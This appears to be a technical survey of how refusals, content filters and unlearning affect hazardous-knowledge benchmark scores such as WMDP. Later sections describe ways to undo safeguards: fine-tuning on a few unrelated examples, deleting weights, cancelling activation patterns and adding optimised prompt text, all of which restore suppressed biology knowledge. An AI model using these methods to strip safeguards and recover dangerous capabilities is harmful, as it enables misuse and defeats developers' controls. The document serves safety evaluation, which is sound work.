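| Llama-3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 39% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 18% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 75% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 43% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 20% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.81 |
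| Qwen-2.5 72B | 21% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The table supports this as a broad trend, with exceptions. Among the Llama models, the gap is widest at eight billion parameters (0.73) and is only 0.50 for Llama-3.1 70B, because that model often complied even with its safeguards in place. The 405-billion-parameter model has the highest accuracy, so its lower product may come from the different method used to remove its safeguards.

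Among the Qwen models, the gap grows from about 0.10 to 0.65. More than half of that growth comes from larger models refusing more often while their safeguards are in place, and the rest comes from their higher accuracy and compliance once the safeguards are gone. A wider gap can therefore mean better safeguards, more knowledge in the model, or both, so readers need the two products as well as the difference between them.

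The main objection to the product is that its factors come from different questions. The chance that a model gives a correct answer to a dangerous request is

P(complies and is correct) = P(complies) × P(correct, given that it complies)

Both terms on the right should describe the same requests, but Dombrowski and colleagues take the second from WMDP's milder questions. They acknowledge that this could make the product too high. They see no safe alternative, because measuring it directly would require dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those could help an attacker.

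Guessing also raises the product. A model with no hazardous knowledge that complies with 95% of requests would score about 0.24, because random guessing picks the right WMDP option a quarter of the time. Open-ended replies have no options to pick from. The product is most useful for comparing one model with and without its safeguards, where accuracy barely changes and the difference depends almost entirely on compliance. It is much less reliable as an absolute measure of danger.

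The paper and its web summary also differ on how closely the two sets of questions are related. In the paper, a language model wrote the compliance requests from lists of dangerous topics, and a safety classifier removed those it rated safe. The web summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), instead describes them as WMDP-Bio questions that the classifier had marked as dangerous and the researchers then reworded as open-ended questions. That would weaken the objection, since both factors would then cover some of the same biology. The paper's account is probably the one to follow, because it is more detailed and gives separate question counts for the three subjects.

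### What the pairs support, and the models nobody has tested

Dombrowski and colleagues take their results to suggest that Meta's safety measures mainly reduce compliance and do not affect dangerous capabilities. The compliance figures support the first claim well, but the second needs more evidence, because a helpful-only version made from a finished model starts with whatever knowledge that model still has. If safety training had erased a fact, undoing the refusals would not restore it, and both versions would get the question wrong. Equal scores show that whatever produced the refusals was not also lowering the multiple-choice score.

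Detecting erasure requires a checkpoint from before safety training. The Gemma and OLMo pairs each include one, and neither pair shows a consistent loss across the three question sets. Other training could have hidden a loss by adding knowledge or test-taking skill, but it would have had to roughly cancel the loss in both models. Ordinary safety training therefore appears to preserve most of the knowledge that WMDP measures. The evidence that refusals do not lower likelihood scores much is strong, but the evidence that nothing was erased is weaker because it comes from two small models and one subject.

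All the models in the table came out in 2024 or early 2025, and they can answer without reasoning at length first. Their safeguards were fairly simple. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the models they studied learned to refuse by training on example replies and on comparisons between better and worse replies, and that the results might differ for models with safeguards designed to survive further training.

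More recent reports usually give scores for only one checkpoint of each model. The four models in Meta's report, which come from several developers, scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on WMDP-Bio. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused any questions, 0.6% in biology and 1.7% in chemistry. Refusals could have lowered its scores by at most those amounts, but without a score from an earlier checkpoint, there is no way to tell whether training changed its knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives one chemistry score per model, including 62.4% for Beam, and xAI's WMDP scores for Grok 4.6 come from the deployed model. Where a developer has also released the base model, outside researchers could test it and compare the scores themselves.

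The results also do not extend to training on the test's own subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes refusal training directed at hazardous biology and counts a drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy as a success.

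## Correcting frontier-model scores for refusals

Likelihood scoring let researchers test Llama and Qwen models without refusals affecting the score much. Outsiders often can't use it on closed frontier models, because many providers don't reveal the probabilities of the answer letters. Evaluators have to grade the models' written responses instead, some of which are refusals.

Harder tests make the problem worse. Many ask for a written explanation, so evaluators can't suppress refusals by telling the model to answer with one letter. Others have many steps, and a refusal at any step can end the task. If a model had an independent 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, it would get through about two thirds of the tasks without refusing (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

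The provider may also run a filter, a separate program that screens requests and replies. If the filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the result provides no information about the model.

### Several scores from one set of replies

Let N be the number of questions, C the number the model answered correctly and R the number it refused. Raw accuracy counts every refusal as a wrong answer:

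raw accuracy = C / N

Answered-only accuracy leaves the refused questions out:

answered-only accuracy = C / (N − R)

Neither formula gives the score the model would have had if it had answered everything. That score must lie between two bounds:

C / N ≤ accuracy without refusals ≤ (C + R) / N

The lower bound assumes the model would have got every refused question wrong, and the upper bound assumes it would have got them all right. On a four-choice test, an evaluator can also credit each refused question with the 1/4 point expected from guessing, which gives a score of (C + R/4) / N, where C is the number of correct answers, R is the number of refusals, and N is the total number of questions.

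Suppose a model refuses 160 of 400 questions and answers 180 correctly:

| Treatment of the 160 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 180 / 400 | 45% |
| Score them at chance | (180 + 40) / 400 | 55% |
| Leave them out | 180 / 240 | 75% |
| Count them as right | (180 + 160) / 400 | 85% |

Two evaluators who received identical replies from a model could therefore publish scores 40 points apart. On a four-choice test, 55% is a more realistic minimum than 45%, because a model that knew nothing about the refused questions would still get about 40 of them right by guessing. On an open-ended test, guesses are almost never right, so the minimum stays at 45%.

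Each pair of scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra consists of these two bounds. The upper bound becomes less informative as refusals increase. A model that refused every question would have a lower bound of 0% and an upper bound of 100%.

Refusals create less uncertainty when the raw score is high. A model that answers 90% of all the questions correctly can't have refused more than 10% of them, so the bounds on its corrected score are at most ten percentage points apart.

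### When refused questions differ from answered ones

Answered-only accuracy is a good estimate if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Two small models came close to this pattern on WMDP, but it may not hold on harder tests. Let r be the share of questions refused, a the accuracy on answered questions and b the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. The accuracy without refusals is

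(1 − r)a + rb

and answered-only accuracy is too high by

a − [(1 − r)a + rb] = r(a − b)

In the example, r is 0.4 and a is 0.75. If the model would have answered half of the refused questions correctly, its accuracy without refusals would be 65%, so the answered-only figure of 75% is ten points too high. If it would have answered 90% of them correctly, the answered-only figure is six points too low.

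Accuracy on answered questions alone may be too high if the model refuses questions about the most hazardous procedures, since these may also be the most specialised. It may be too low if the model refuses easy questions because they name a dangerous virus. If the model refuses the most hazardous questions and answers the mild ones, the score also omits much of the knowledge the test was supposed to measure.

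These errors can reverse a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an earlier checkpoint refused nothing and answered 280 of the same 400 questions correctly, or 70%. The later checkpoint's answered-only accuracy of 75% looks like a five-point gain, while its raw accuracy of 45% looks like a 25-point loss. But if the earlier checkpoint also got 180 right among the 240 questions that the later one answered, accuracy on those questions hasn't changed. The earlier checkpoint's overall accuracy was below 75% because it answered only 100 of the other 160 questions correctly, or 62.5%, and the later checkpoint refused those questions.

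Evaluators should compare the checkpoints on the questions that both answered and report the other questions separately. This comparison can't show how the model's knowledge changed on the refused questions. The later checkpoint's score on all the questions could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, so the true change could be anything from a 25-point loss to a 15-point gain.

Models may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, so the score also depends on how the answers are averaged. Suppose an evaluator asks two questions ten times each. The model answers one every time and is right nine times, but answers the other only twice and is right once. Pooling the 12 answers gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. Averaging the two questions' accuracies gives (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. Pooling gives little weight to questions that the model usually refuses, so it makes the bias worse when those questions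 are harder. Averaging by question avoids that, but it relies on very few answers for some questions.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. OpenAI's biological content filter was off, so any refusals came from the model itself. SecureBio ran four question-and-answer tests on the more recent checkpoint, at least ten times each. To compare it with other models, SecureBio used "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out refusals. Its charts also mark any model that refused more than a quarter of a test.

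GPT-5.5's scores on three of the tests needed almost no correction. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 56.2% on a similar test of molecular biology, and refused no questions on either. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, it scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the time.

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the pathogen test when refused questions were excluded. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. In molecular biology, only Opus 4 scored higher with refusals excluded, and it refused more than half of the questions.

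These results do not establish that either model knows more than GPT-5.5 about dangerous pathogens. If GPT-5.4's accuracy on the questions it answered were 65%, just above GPT-5.5's score, its accuracy had it answered every question would be between 42% and 77%. With the same answered-only accuracy and a 90% refusal rate, the range for Opus 4 would be 6.5% to 96.5%. The few questions that Opus 4 answered may have been unusually easy or mild. SecureBio could check this by scoring GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

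The remaining test, World Class Bio, asks 96 open-ended questions about biology that only a handful of experts know. The bounds below treat every score as answered-only accuracy:

| Model | Refusal rate | Answered-only accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | 63.2% | 53% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | 57.2% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | 56.2% | 47% | 63% |
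| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 has the lowest answered-only accuracy of the four models, but its range overlaps with those of the other three. The older models may have more hazardous knowledge, or they may have refused the questions they would have got wrong.

### Refusals that contain answers

The formulas so far assume that a refusal earns no points. SecureBio found exceptions when it gave GPT-5.5 longer tasks. In nine tasks on using protein-design software, the model often said it couldn't help and offered a safer alternative, which sometimes met the requirements of the original task. In other runs it refused and then carried on with the work. On a separate task about DNA screening, GPT-5.5 refused partly or completely in 23% of runs, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

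On several of the protein-design tasks, the raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which is possible only if some refused runs earned points. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, so N − R is zero and answered-only accuracy is undefined, even though the model earned a raw score.

Evaluators can adjust the formulas by counting these cases. If K is the number of replies that contain both a refusal and a correct answer, then

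answered-only accuracy = (C − K) / (N − R)

upper bound = (C + R − K) / N

If 20 of the 180 correct replies in the example also contained a refusal, answered-only accuracy would fall from 75% to 67% and the upper bound from 85% to 80%. Raw accuracy would stay at 45%. An estimate of what a user could get from the model should count these replies as correct, even if they open with a refusal.

### Refusals by the filter and by the model

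SecureBio could attribute refusals to GPT-5.5 itself because the filter was off, but most outside evaluators have to test a model with the filter on. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) developed a way to count the model's refusals separately from the filter's. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published biology research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. They ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent.

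Filter refusals were identified from the fixed message or code that each provider returns when it blocks a request. For the remaining runs, another language model read the whole record of each run and judged whether the tested model had declined. In most combinations, the filter caused more refusals than the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

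The 4% figure understates how readily the model refuses, because the model never saw the tasks that the filter had blocked. It refused 4 of every 60 tasks that reached it, or about 7%. If f is the share of requests blocked by the filter and m is the share of the remaining requests refused by the model, then

share answered = (1 − f)(1 − m)

For GPT-5.5 this is 0.60 × 0.93, or about 56%. An evaluator studying safety training needs m, because f depends on a separate program that the provider can change without retraining the model. Even m may be misleading if the filter removes the requests the model would be most likely to refuse.

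Changing the wording of a prompt can also greatly alter the model's own refusal rate without affecting the filter's. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether to accept each routine task instead of doing it, the filter again blocked 40% of tasks. The model's own refusals rose to 20% of all tasks, or a third of those that reached the model.

The pattern of refusals suggests that filters react largely to vocabulary. Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks, which often mentioned pathogens or toxins openly. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). On a knowledge test, a filter of this kind might block easy questions that contain alarming words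 and let through difficult ones that don't. It would then be hard to predict whether accuracy on the answered questions alone is too high or too low.

Evaluators need to count technical failures separately. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no scored verdict. Adding such failures to R overstates the refusal rate, and counting them as wrong answers understates the model's ability.

Comparisons between models can also mislead if safety filters were on for only one of them. SecureBio also tested the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on *BioTIER*, which has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. The checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but the GPT-5.4 figure included refusals by OpenAI's safety classifiers, which were off for GPT-5.5. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about which model would refuse more accurately in ordinary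 use.

### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by also testing a version without refusals, as OpenAI did in its 2024 report on o1. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, did the same and included some results for both versions of o1. Each version found a genome file in a public archive in 83% of attempts, so the mitigations did not change the score on that harmless task.

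OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* followed soon afterwards. Deep research is a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and writes reports, built on an early version of o3. The two cards contain the following pairs:

| Model | Test | Form of answer | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | WMDP biology | Multiple choice | 90% | 90% |
| Deep research | Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 62% | 55% |
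| Deep research | Biological threat questions | Long written answer | Above 20% in every category | 0% |
| o3-mini | Practical knowledge of threat creation | Multiple choice | 68% | 63% or lower |
| o3-mini | Errors in laboratory protocols | Short written answer | 18% | 23% |
| o3-mini | Ordering DNA through a browser | Actions on a website | 92% | 0% |

Deep research is a clear example of how the form of the answer affects scores. Its WMDP score was the same before and after mitigation, but its score on the long written questions fell to zero because the launched model reliably refused them. A loss of knowledge could not explain that pattern so neatly. The WMDP result has weaknesses, though. Both versions could browse the web while taking a public test, and OpenAI considered the questions contaminated, meaning that the model may have already seen them or discussions of them. OpenAI also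 used 1,520 biology questions, more than the current version of the test contains, so the score isn't directly comparable with scores on that version.

The seven-point fall in virology is harder to explain. Refusals could account for all of it if the launched model refused about 40 of the 350 questions and answered the rest as accurately as the pre-mitigation version. Chance could also explain much of it, since the fall is about 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The training itself is another possible cause. According to the web edition of OpenAI's *Deep Research* card, the pre-mitigation model lacked the additional safety training and also had a different post-training procedure, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

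o3-mini's higher score on laboratory protocols after mitigation can't be due to refusals, which would lower it. The test has only 108 questions, so the difference is five or six answers and may be chance. The fall from 92% to zero in ordering DNA looks like refusal, but it could also come from some failure to use the website. A count of refused attempts would distinguish the two.

OpenAI sometimes left out post-mitigation scores because of refusals. For o3-mini and its predecessors, biologists compared thousands of model answers with experts' answers. OpenAI published combined win rates only for the pre-mitigation models, because the post-mitigation models consistently refused questions about certain stages of threat creation. This avoids a misleading average, but readers can't use the win rates to measure the effect of the mitigations.

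In cybersecurity tests, the conditions can affect scores more than the mitigations do. When browsing was off, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation deep research model to get better results but did not do this for the launched model, so comparing their scores would also measure the effect of those adjustments. Browsing raised the launched model's score on college-level hacking challenges from 55% to 91%, mainly because the model found hints and solutions online.

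### xAI's WMDP scores

xAI publishes WMDP scores in all three subjects, but each card gives one set of scores per model instead of a pair with and without safeguards. The descriptions of what xAI tested have changed from card to card:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | xAI's description of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, through the programming interface | 87% | 83% | 79% | Removed |
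| Grok 4 Fast | 85.2% | 77.5% | 81.4% | Removed |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 90% | 91% | "Pre-mitigation" |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% | No production safeguards |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% | No production safeguards |

As with Grok 4.6, xAI may have removed only the safeguards outside the weights. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), those safeguards for Grok 4 were a refusal policy in the system prompt and filters on requests. xAI also trained Grok 4 Fast on demonstrations of correct refusals, and that training would still affect its answers.

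xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) doesn't make clear whether its "pre-mitigation" scores come from a model that has had refusal training. It defines "pre-mitigation" as performance before xAI implements safeguards, and lists refusal training among those safeguards. But xAI also states that its results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it says otherwise, and that checkpoint has had refusal training. The scores may come from an earlier checkpoint, or from the final one with only its filters and system prompt removed.

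If xAI counted refusals as wrong answers, refusals can't have lowered these scores by much. Grok 4.20 could have refused at most 9% of the biology questions, and Grok 4.6 at most 10%. The effect on the cybersecurity scores is less certain. Grok 4.5 scored about seven points below both Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, a gap far too large to be due to chance. It may have had less cybersecurity knowledge, refused more questions or received a different prompt. Up to 16.8% of its answers could have been refusals, which would be enough to explain the whole gap.

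xAI does give refusal counts in a test of AI development work, where it compared Grok 4.6 with other companies' models on 29 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two, and xAI left them out of its score of 52.1%. The bounds for the full set are

(0.521 × 27) / 29 ≈ 48.5% and (0.521 × 27 + 2) / 29 ≈ 55.4%

Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, so it would still be ahead even if GPT-5.6 Sol had completed both refused tasks perfectly. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.6%, which is within the bounds for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the refusals could have changed the order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote giving the number of refusals was enough to work this out.

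For a test of software exploits, xAI handled other companies' refusals differently, taking scores for their models without safeguards from the companies' own system cards where it could. This avoids refusals but introduces any differences in how the companies ran the test. Sometimes no such score exists. According to *BioTIER*, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards would likely match or exceed Opus 4.7 on capabilities relevant to biological risk. That is a reasonable warning about the model, but it doesn't provide a number to compare with another score.

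### What a published score has to state

A reader needs four facts before using a score in a before-and-after comparison:

- Which checkpoint the evaluator tested, and whether it had refusal training. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports refusal tests on the final release checkpoint and capability tests on a near-release one, so the two sets of results may describe slightly different weights.
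- Whether filters and safety instructions were on. "Without safeguards" is too vague if the model still has its trained refusals. The evaluator should also say whether the model could browse the web or use other tools.
- How many questions the model and the filter each refused, out of how many asked. Technical failures and refusals that contain a correct answer should have separate counts.
- Whether refused questions counted as wrong, counted as right, received a chance score or were left out.

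A complete statement can be short: "We tested the final release checkpoint, which had refusal training, with filters and browsing off. It answered 180 of 400 four-choice questions correctly and refused 160, which we counted as wrong. No refusal contained a correct answer, and no run failed." A reader can calculate every score in the worked example from these figures. Comparing two checkpoints on the questions that both answered also requires the result for each question, which evaluators can publish by question number without revealing the questions.

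## Testing whether unlearned or refused knowledge is still there

Ordinary safety training hardly changes a WMDP score when evaluators use likelihood scoring, but unlearning can lower it almost to chance. Researchers check whether the weights still contain the tested facts by trying to restore the score without teaching the model any of those facts.

### How unlearning lowers a score

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, trains a few layers of a finished model on two kinds of text. Let M(t) be the activations at token t in the model being trained, M₀(t) the activations in the original model, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets how far to push. The two terms of the training loss are

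L_forget = average of |M(t) − c·u|² over hazardous text

L_retain = average of |M(t) − M₀(t)|² over ordinary text

The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards one meaningless point, whatever the text is about. The later layers then receive much the same input from every hazardous question, so the model's choice of letter has little to do with the right answer and the score drops towards 25%. The second term protects the model's other abilities.

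*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that when a prompt contains hazardous keywords, RMU disturbs the model's activations for the rest of the prompt. The model then writes gibberish instead of refusing.

Other methods act on the model's output. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse to make chosen text less probable, but it easily ruins the whole model. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a more stable version of the same idea. Researchers usually add a term that rewards the model for keeping its answers on harmless subjects.

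In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, RMU's immediate predecessor, CUT, did far better than the older methods. Three of those methods lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by 6 to 20 points and its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU by 5 to 17. CUT lowered the biology score by 36 points and the MMLU score by only 1.5. It did much more damage in subjects close to the hazardous material, lowering the score on MMLU's introductory virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%.

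Li and colleagues claimed that unlearning had removed the knowledge. Besides the scores, they reported that linear probes failed to read the answers from the activations. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts, which succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B. After CUT, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. In the later version of the paper, they conclude that RMU "successfully removes information" tested by the withheld biology questions, but acknowledge that unlearning does not address the risk of someone retraining an open-weight model on the lost material.

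This evidence is weaker than it looks because the jailbreak search used one question from each of two subjects and, more importantly, both tests leave RMU's disturbance of the activations in place. The probes can therefore miss facts that are still in the weights, as Deeb and Roger objected. Łucki and colleagues make a similar point about the jailbreak search, arguing that the noise in the activations can be enough to make it fail.

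### The logic of a recovery test

A recovery test starts with a model whose exam score has fallen. The researcher changes the model or its input in a way that supplies no facts about the exam's subject, then repeats the exam. If the score rises again, the facts must have stayed in the weights.

Further training is the most common change, but a model that then answers correctly may have learned the facts again. This could have happened in Li and colleagues' retraining experiment, because the training text covered the subject they had tried to remove. Training on text that contains almost no information about the test answers addresses this problem.

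The definition of complete removal that Deeb and Roger proposed shows why this works. Let Y be the true answer to a question, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, T the text used for further training and θᵣ the weights after it. The final weights depend only on U(θ), T and random choices made during training, so

I(θᵣ; Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y) + I(T; Y | U(θ))

The last term is the information the text adds about the answer Y for someone who already has the unlearned weights. If it is zero, anything the retrained model knows about Y was already in those weights. If unlearning had also removed the knowledge completely, the other term on the right would be zero too, and the retrained model could do no better than guess.

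Researchers can't calculate these terms for a real model, so they choose the text by subject. General biology with the hazardous papers removed is a fairly good control, though it may still teach useful background. Wikipedia articles on mixed subjects are safer, and school mathematics is safer still. Using very few examples also helps, because ten short documents cannot teach the answers to hundreds of specialised questions.

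Two further checks rule out other explanations. Giving the original model the same training shows whether that training raises scores anyway, for instance through practice with exam questions. Such practice raised a score by only two points in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, so it is unlikely to explain a gain of 30. A general-knowledge exam shows whether the model improved overall or only on the lost subject.

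The result is easier to compare across models as a share of the lost points. If S₀ is the original score, Sᵤ the score after unlearning and Sᵣ the score after the recovery test, then

share regained = (Sᵣ − Sᵤ) / (S₀ − Sᵤ)

A model that fell from 64 to 30 and returned to 47 has regained half of what it lost.

### Ten unrelated examples

Łucki and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with refusal training on the same model, Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU checkpoint that the method's developers had released and made the other two versions themselves. For refusal training, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model to prefer some replies over others, to teach refusals on the hazardous subjects. They scored every version by likelihood to detect knowledge that a model might otherwise refuse to reveal.

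They then trained each version on ten examples about general biology, from a collection that excludes the papers used for unlearning:

| | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| WMDP-Bio after ten unrelated examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Share of lost points regained | – | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| MMLU before the ten examples | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

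The RMU version gained 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers on the 1,273 questions. To explain that gain, each of the ten examples would have had to teach it 40 answers, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have survived RMU. MMLU scores fell by less than two points during the extra training, so the models recovered this knowledge without losing much other knowledge.

After training on 1,000 examples from the same collection, all three versions regained their full scores. That result is harder to interpret, because 1,000 passages of general biology could teach a model something relevant. After training on five examples from the hazardous collection, RMU scored 62.4%, NPO 47.4% and DPO 57.3%. These scores are no better overall than those after ten unrelated examples, so the recovery seems to depend little on the text's subject.

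Łucki and colleagues also used four methods that involve no further training:

| What they did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read answers from the model's intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Cancelled a pattern of activations linked to the lost score | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Added computer-generated text to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleted a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

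The relearning objection barely applies to these results. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score by 24 points, and deleting weights does not teach a model virology. Cancelling the activation pattern returned the RMU model's score to its original level. The researchers found that pattern using the original model, but they cancelled it in the same way for every question, so this could not have supplied the answers to particular questions. A version of this method that used only the unlearned model still reached 54.6%.

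The RMU model regained more than either of the other models in every test except the one on intermediate layers (first row). Its score there stayed near chance, so someone who ran only that test would be misled into thinking it had lost the most knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does. One objection is that RMU was designed for models behind an interface, where users can't alter weights or activations. The researchers accept this difference, but they wanted to find out what remains in the weights, and full access to the model is the right way to test that. A developer who wants to know how well RMU protects a hosted model needs other evidence. The prompt result comes closest, since any user can type extra text, but the researchers needed access to the model's internals to find the text that worked.

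A second limitation is that the experiment covered only one small model from 2023. However, other researchers found similar results at about the same time. Łucki and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who tested eight ways of removing capabilities and found that attacks could undo each of them to some extent. They also cite Doshi and Stickland, who recovered moderate amounts of knowledge using only prompts.

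### The cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity scores had less room to recover. Zephyr-7B began at 42.6%, and the RMU checkpoint, the same one used in the biology tests, scored 27.7%. Łucki and colleagues made new NPO and DPO versions for cybersecurity, and these scored 32.7% and 33.5%. After training on five examples from the hazardous collection, the RMU, NPO and DPO models scored between 40.0% and 41.7%.

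Part of the score range has little to do with dangerous knowledge, so what looks like nearly complete recovery may not be. Easley and Farquhar judged that about one in six WMDP-Cyber questions is harmless. If Zephyr-7B did as well on those as it originally did on the whole test and guessed at the rest, it would score about 28%. If it got every harmless question right and guessed at the rest, it would score 37%. Only 6 to 15 points therefore separate a Zephyr-7B that has lost the dangerous knowledge from one that has all of it. In biology the gap is about 24 points, assuming a model without the knowledge would score 40%.

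Łucki and colleagues describe the cybersecurity results as more volatile and base their main conclusions on biology. In one case, cancelling the activation pattern in the NPO version left it with 23.4% on WMDP-Cyber and 25.6% on MMLU. The intervention had broken the model, so its low WMDP-Cyber score is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. A general-knowledge exam is therefore necessary whether a recovery test succeeds or fails.

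### Refusal training can lower a likelihood score

In the earlier comparisons of instruct and helpful-only models, likelihood scoring detected knowledge despite refusals. But Łucki and colleagues' refusal training lowered the likelihood score from 64.4% to 27.9%, further than RMU or NPO did, even though most of the knowledge remained.

The explanation lies in what they trained the model to avoid. DPO learns from pairs of replies, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). If P is the probability that the model now gives a reply and P₀ the probability that the original model gave it, training minimises

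L = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β · log[P(w)/P₀(w)] − β · log[P(l)/P₀(l)])

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more probable and the rejected reply less probable. In most safety training, the rejected reply is a harmful answer to an open-ended request. Łucki and colleagues instead used four-option multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from hazardous biology papers. The preferred reply was a refusal, and the rejected reply was the letter of the correct answer followed by the answer itself.

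Their training therefore lowered the probability of the correct letter itself, in the same format as WMDP. Likelihood scoring can ignore the probability of a refusal, but it can't undo a change in how the model ranks the four letters. *Mark, Don't Erase* counts a lower WMDP-Bio score after targeted refusal training as a success, and that result should be interpreted with this limitation in mind.

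The effect also spread to subjects outside the training. The version trained to refuse hazardous biology scored 33.5% on the cybersecurity questions, almost exactly the same as the version trained to refuse cybersecurity. In chemistry, the biology version scored 28.6%, compared with 41.6% for the cybersecurity version. The biology training may have taught the model to treat dangerous-sounding exam questions alike. But the fall in MMLU shows that the training also did some general damage, so refusal may not explain all of the spread.

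In early trial versions, the drop in score could depend on whether the questions used the chat template. One version, trained only with the template, scored 28.7% with it and 46.8% without it. Another, trained only without the template, scored 45.9% without it and 61.7% with it, close to the original model's 63.5%. An evaluator could have found much of the missing knowledge in these versions by running the exam with and without the template. Łucki and colleagues addressed this by adding the template to half of the training examples in their final versions.

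Someone can also train a model to give wrong answers, which would lower even a likelihood score without removing any facts. So a near-chance likelihood score is good evidence of missing knowledge only if nobody has trained the model to do badly on this kind of question.

### When only part of the score returns

The NPO version regained 66% of its lost points after ten examples. It may have lost the other third for good, or ten examples may have been too few to bring it back. Łucki and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, writing that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". Their result with 1,000 examples supports the second, although that much biology text could have taught the model something new.

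NPO also did more general damage than RMU, lowering MMLU by six points compared with one point for RMU. A model that has become worse overall may fail to regain its old biology score even if it still has the facts.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, cancelled a single pattern of activations in an RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The model became mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and regained much of its knowledge, but not all. They suggested that RMU has two parts: a shallow one that floods the model with junk, and a deeper one that still blocks some knowledge once the junk is gone. Łucki and colleagues measured a score of 54.2% with this method, ten points below the original model's. They reached 64.7% by looking for a separate pattern at each layer. As far as multiple-choice questions can show, the knowledge behind the missing ten points was still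 in the weights, and the first test was too weak to recover it.

The share regained also depends on what a model with none of the hazardous knowledge would score. O'Brien and colleagues' models without the hazardous biology still scored about 40% on WMDP-Bio. If a recovery test raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 40%, the model may therefore have regained only its ability to handle exam questions. Deleting weights raised the NPO version's score from 29.5% to 40.4%, which by this reasoning is not evidence that hazardous knowledge survived.

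If the baseline is 40% instead of each model's lowest score, the shares regained after ten examples fall to about 89% for RMU, 52% for NPO and 70% for DPO. These figures are rough because the 40% comes from different models, but they still support the main finding that all three versions had kept a large part of the hazardous knowledge.

One clear success in a recovery test shows that the knowledge survived, even if many other tests failed. If every test fails, how strongly this suggests the knowledge was removed depends on how many tests the researchers ran and how strong those tests were. The best summary of several tests on one checkpoint is the highest score any of them reached, provided the training text contained no answers.

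### Relearning some facts to recover others

Training on unrelated text avoids the objection that the model relearned the knowledge from the new text, but it may be a poor way to recover lost knowledge. Training on text about the lost subject might work better, though the model could then be relearning the knowledge instead of recovering it.

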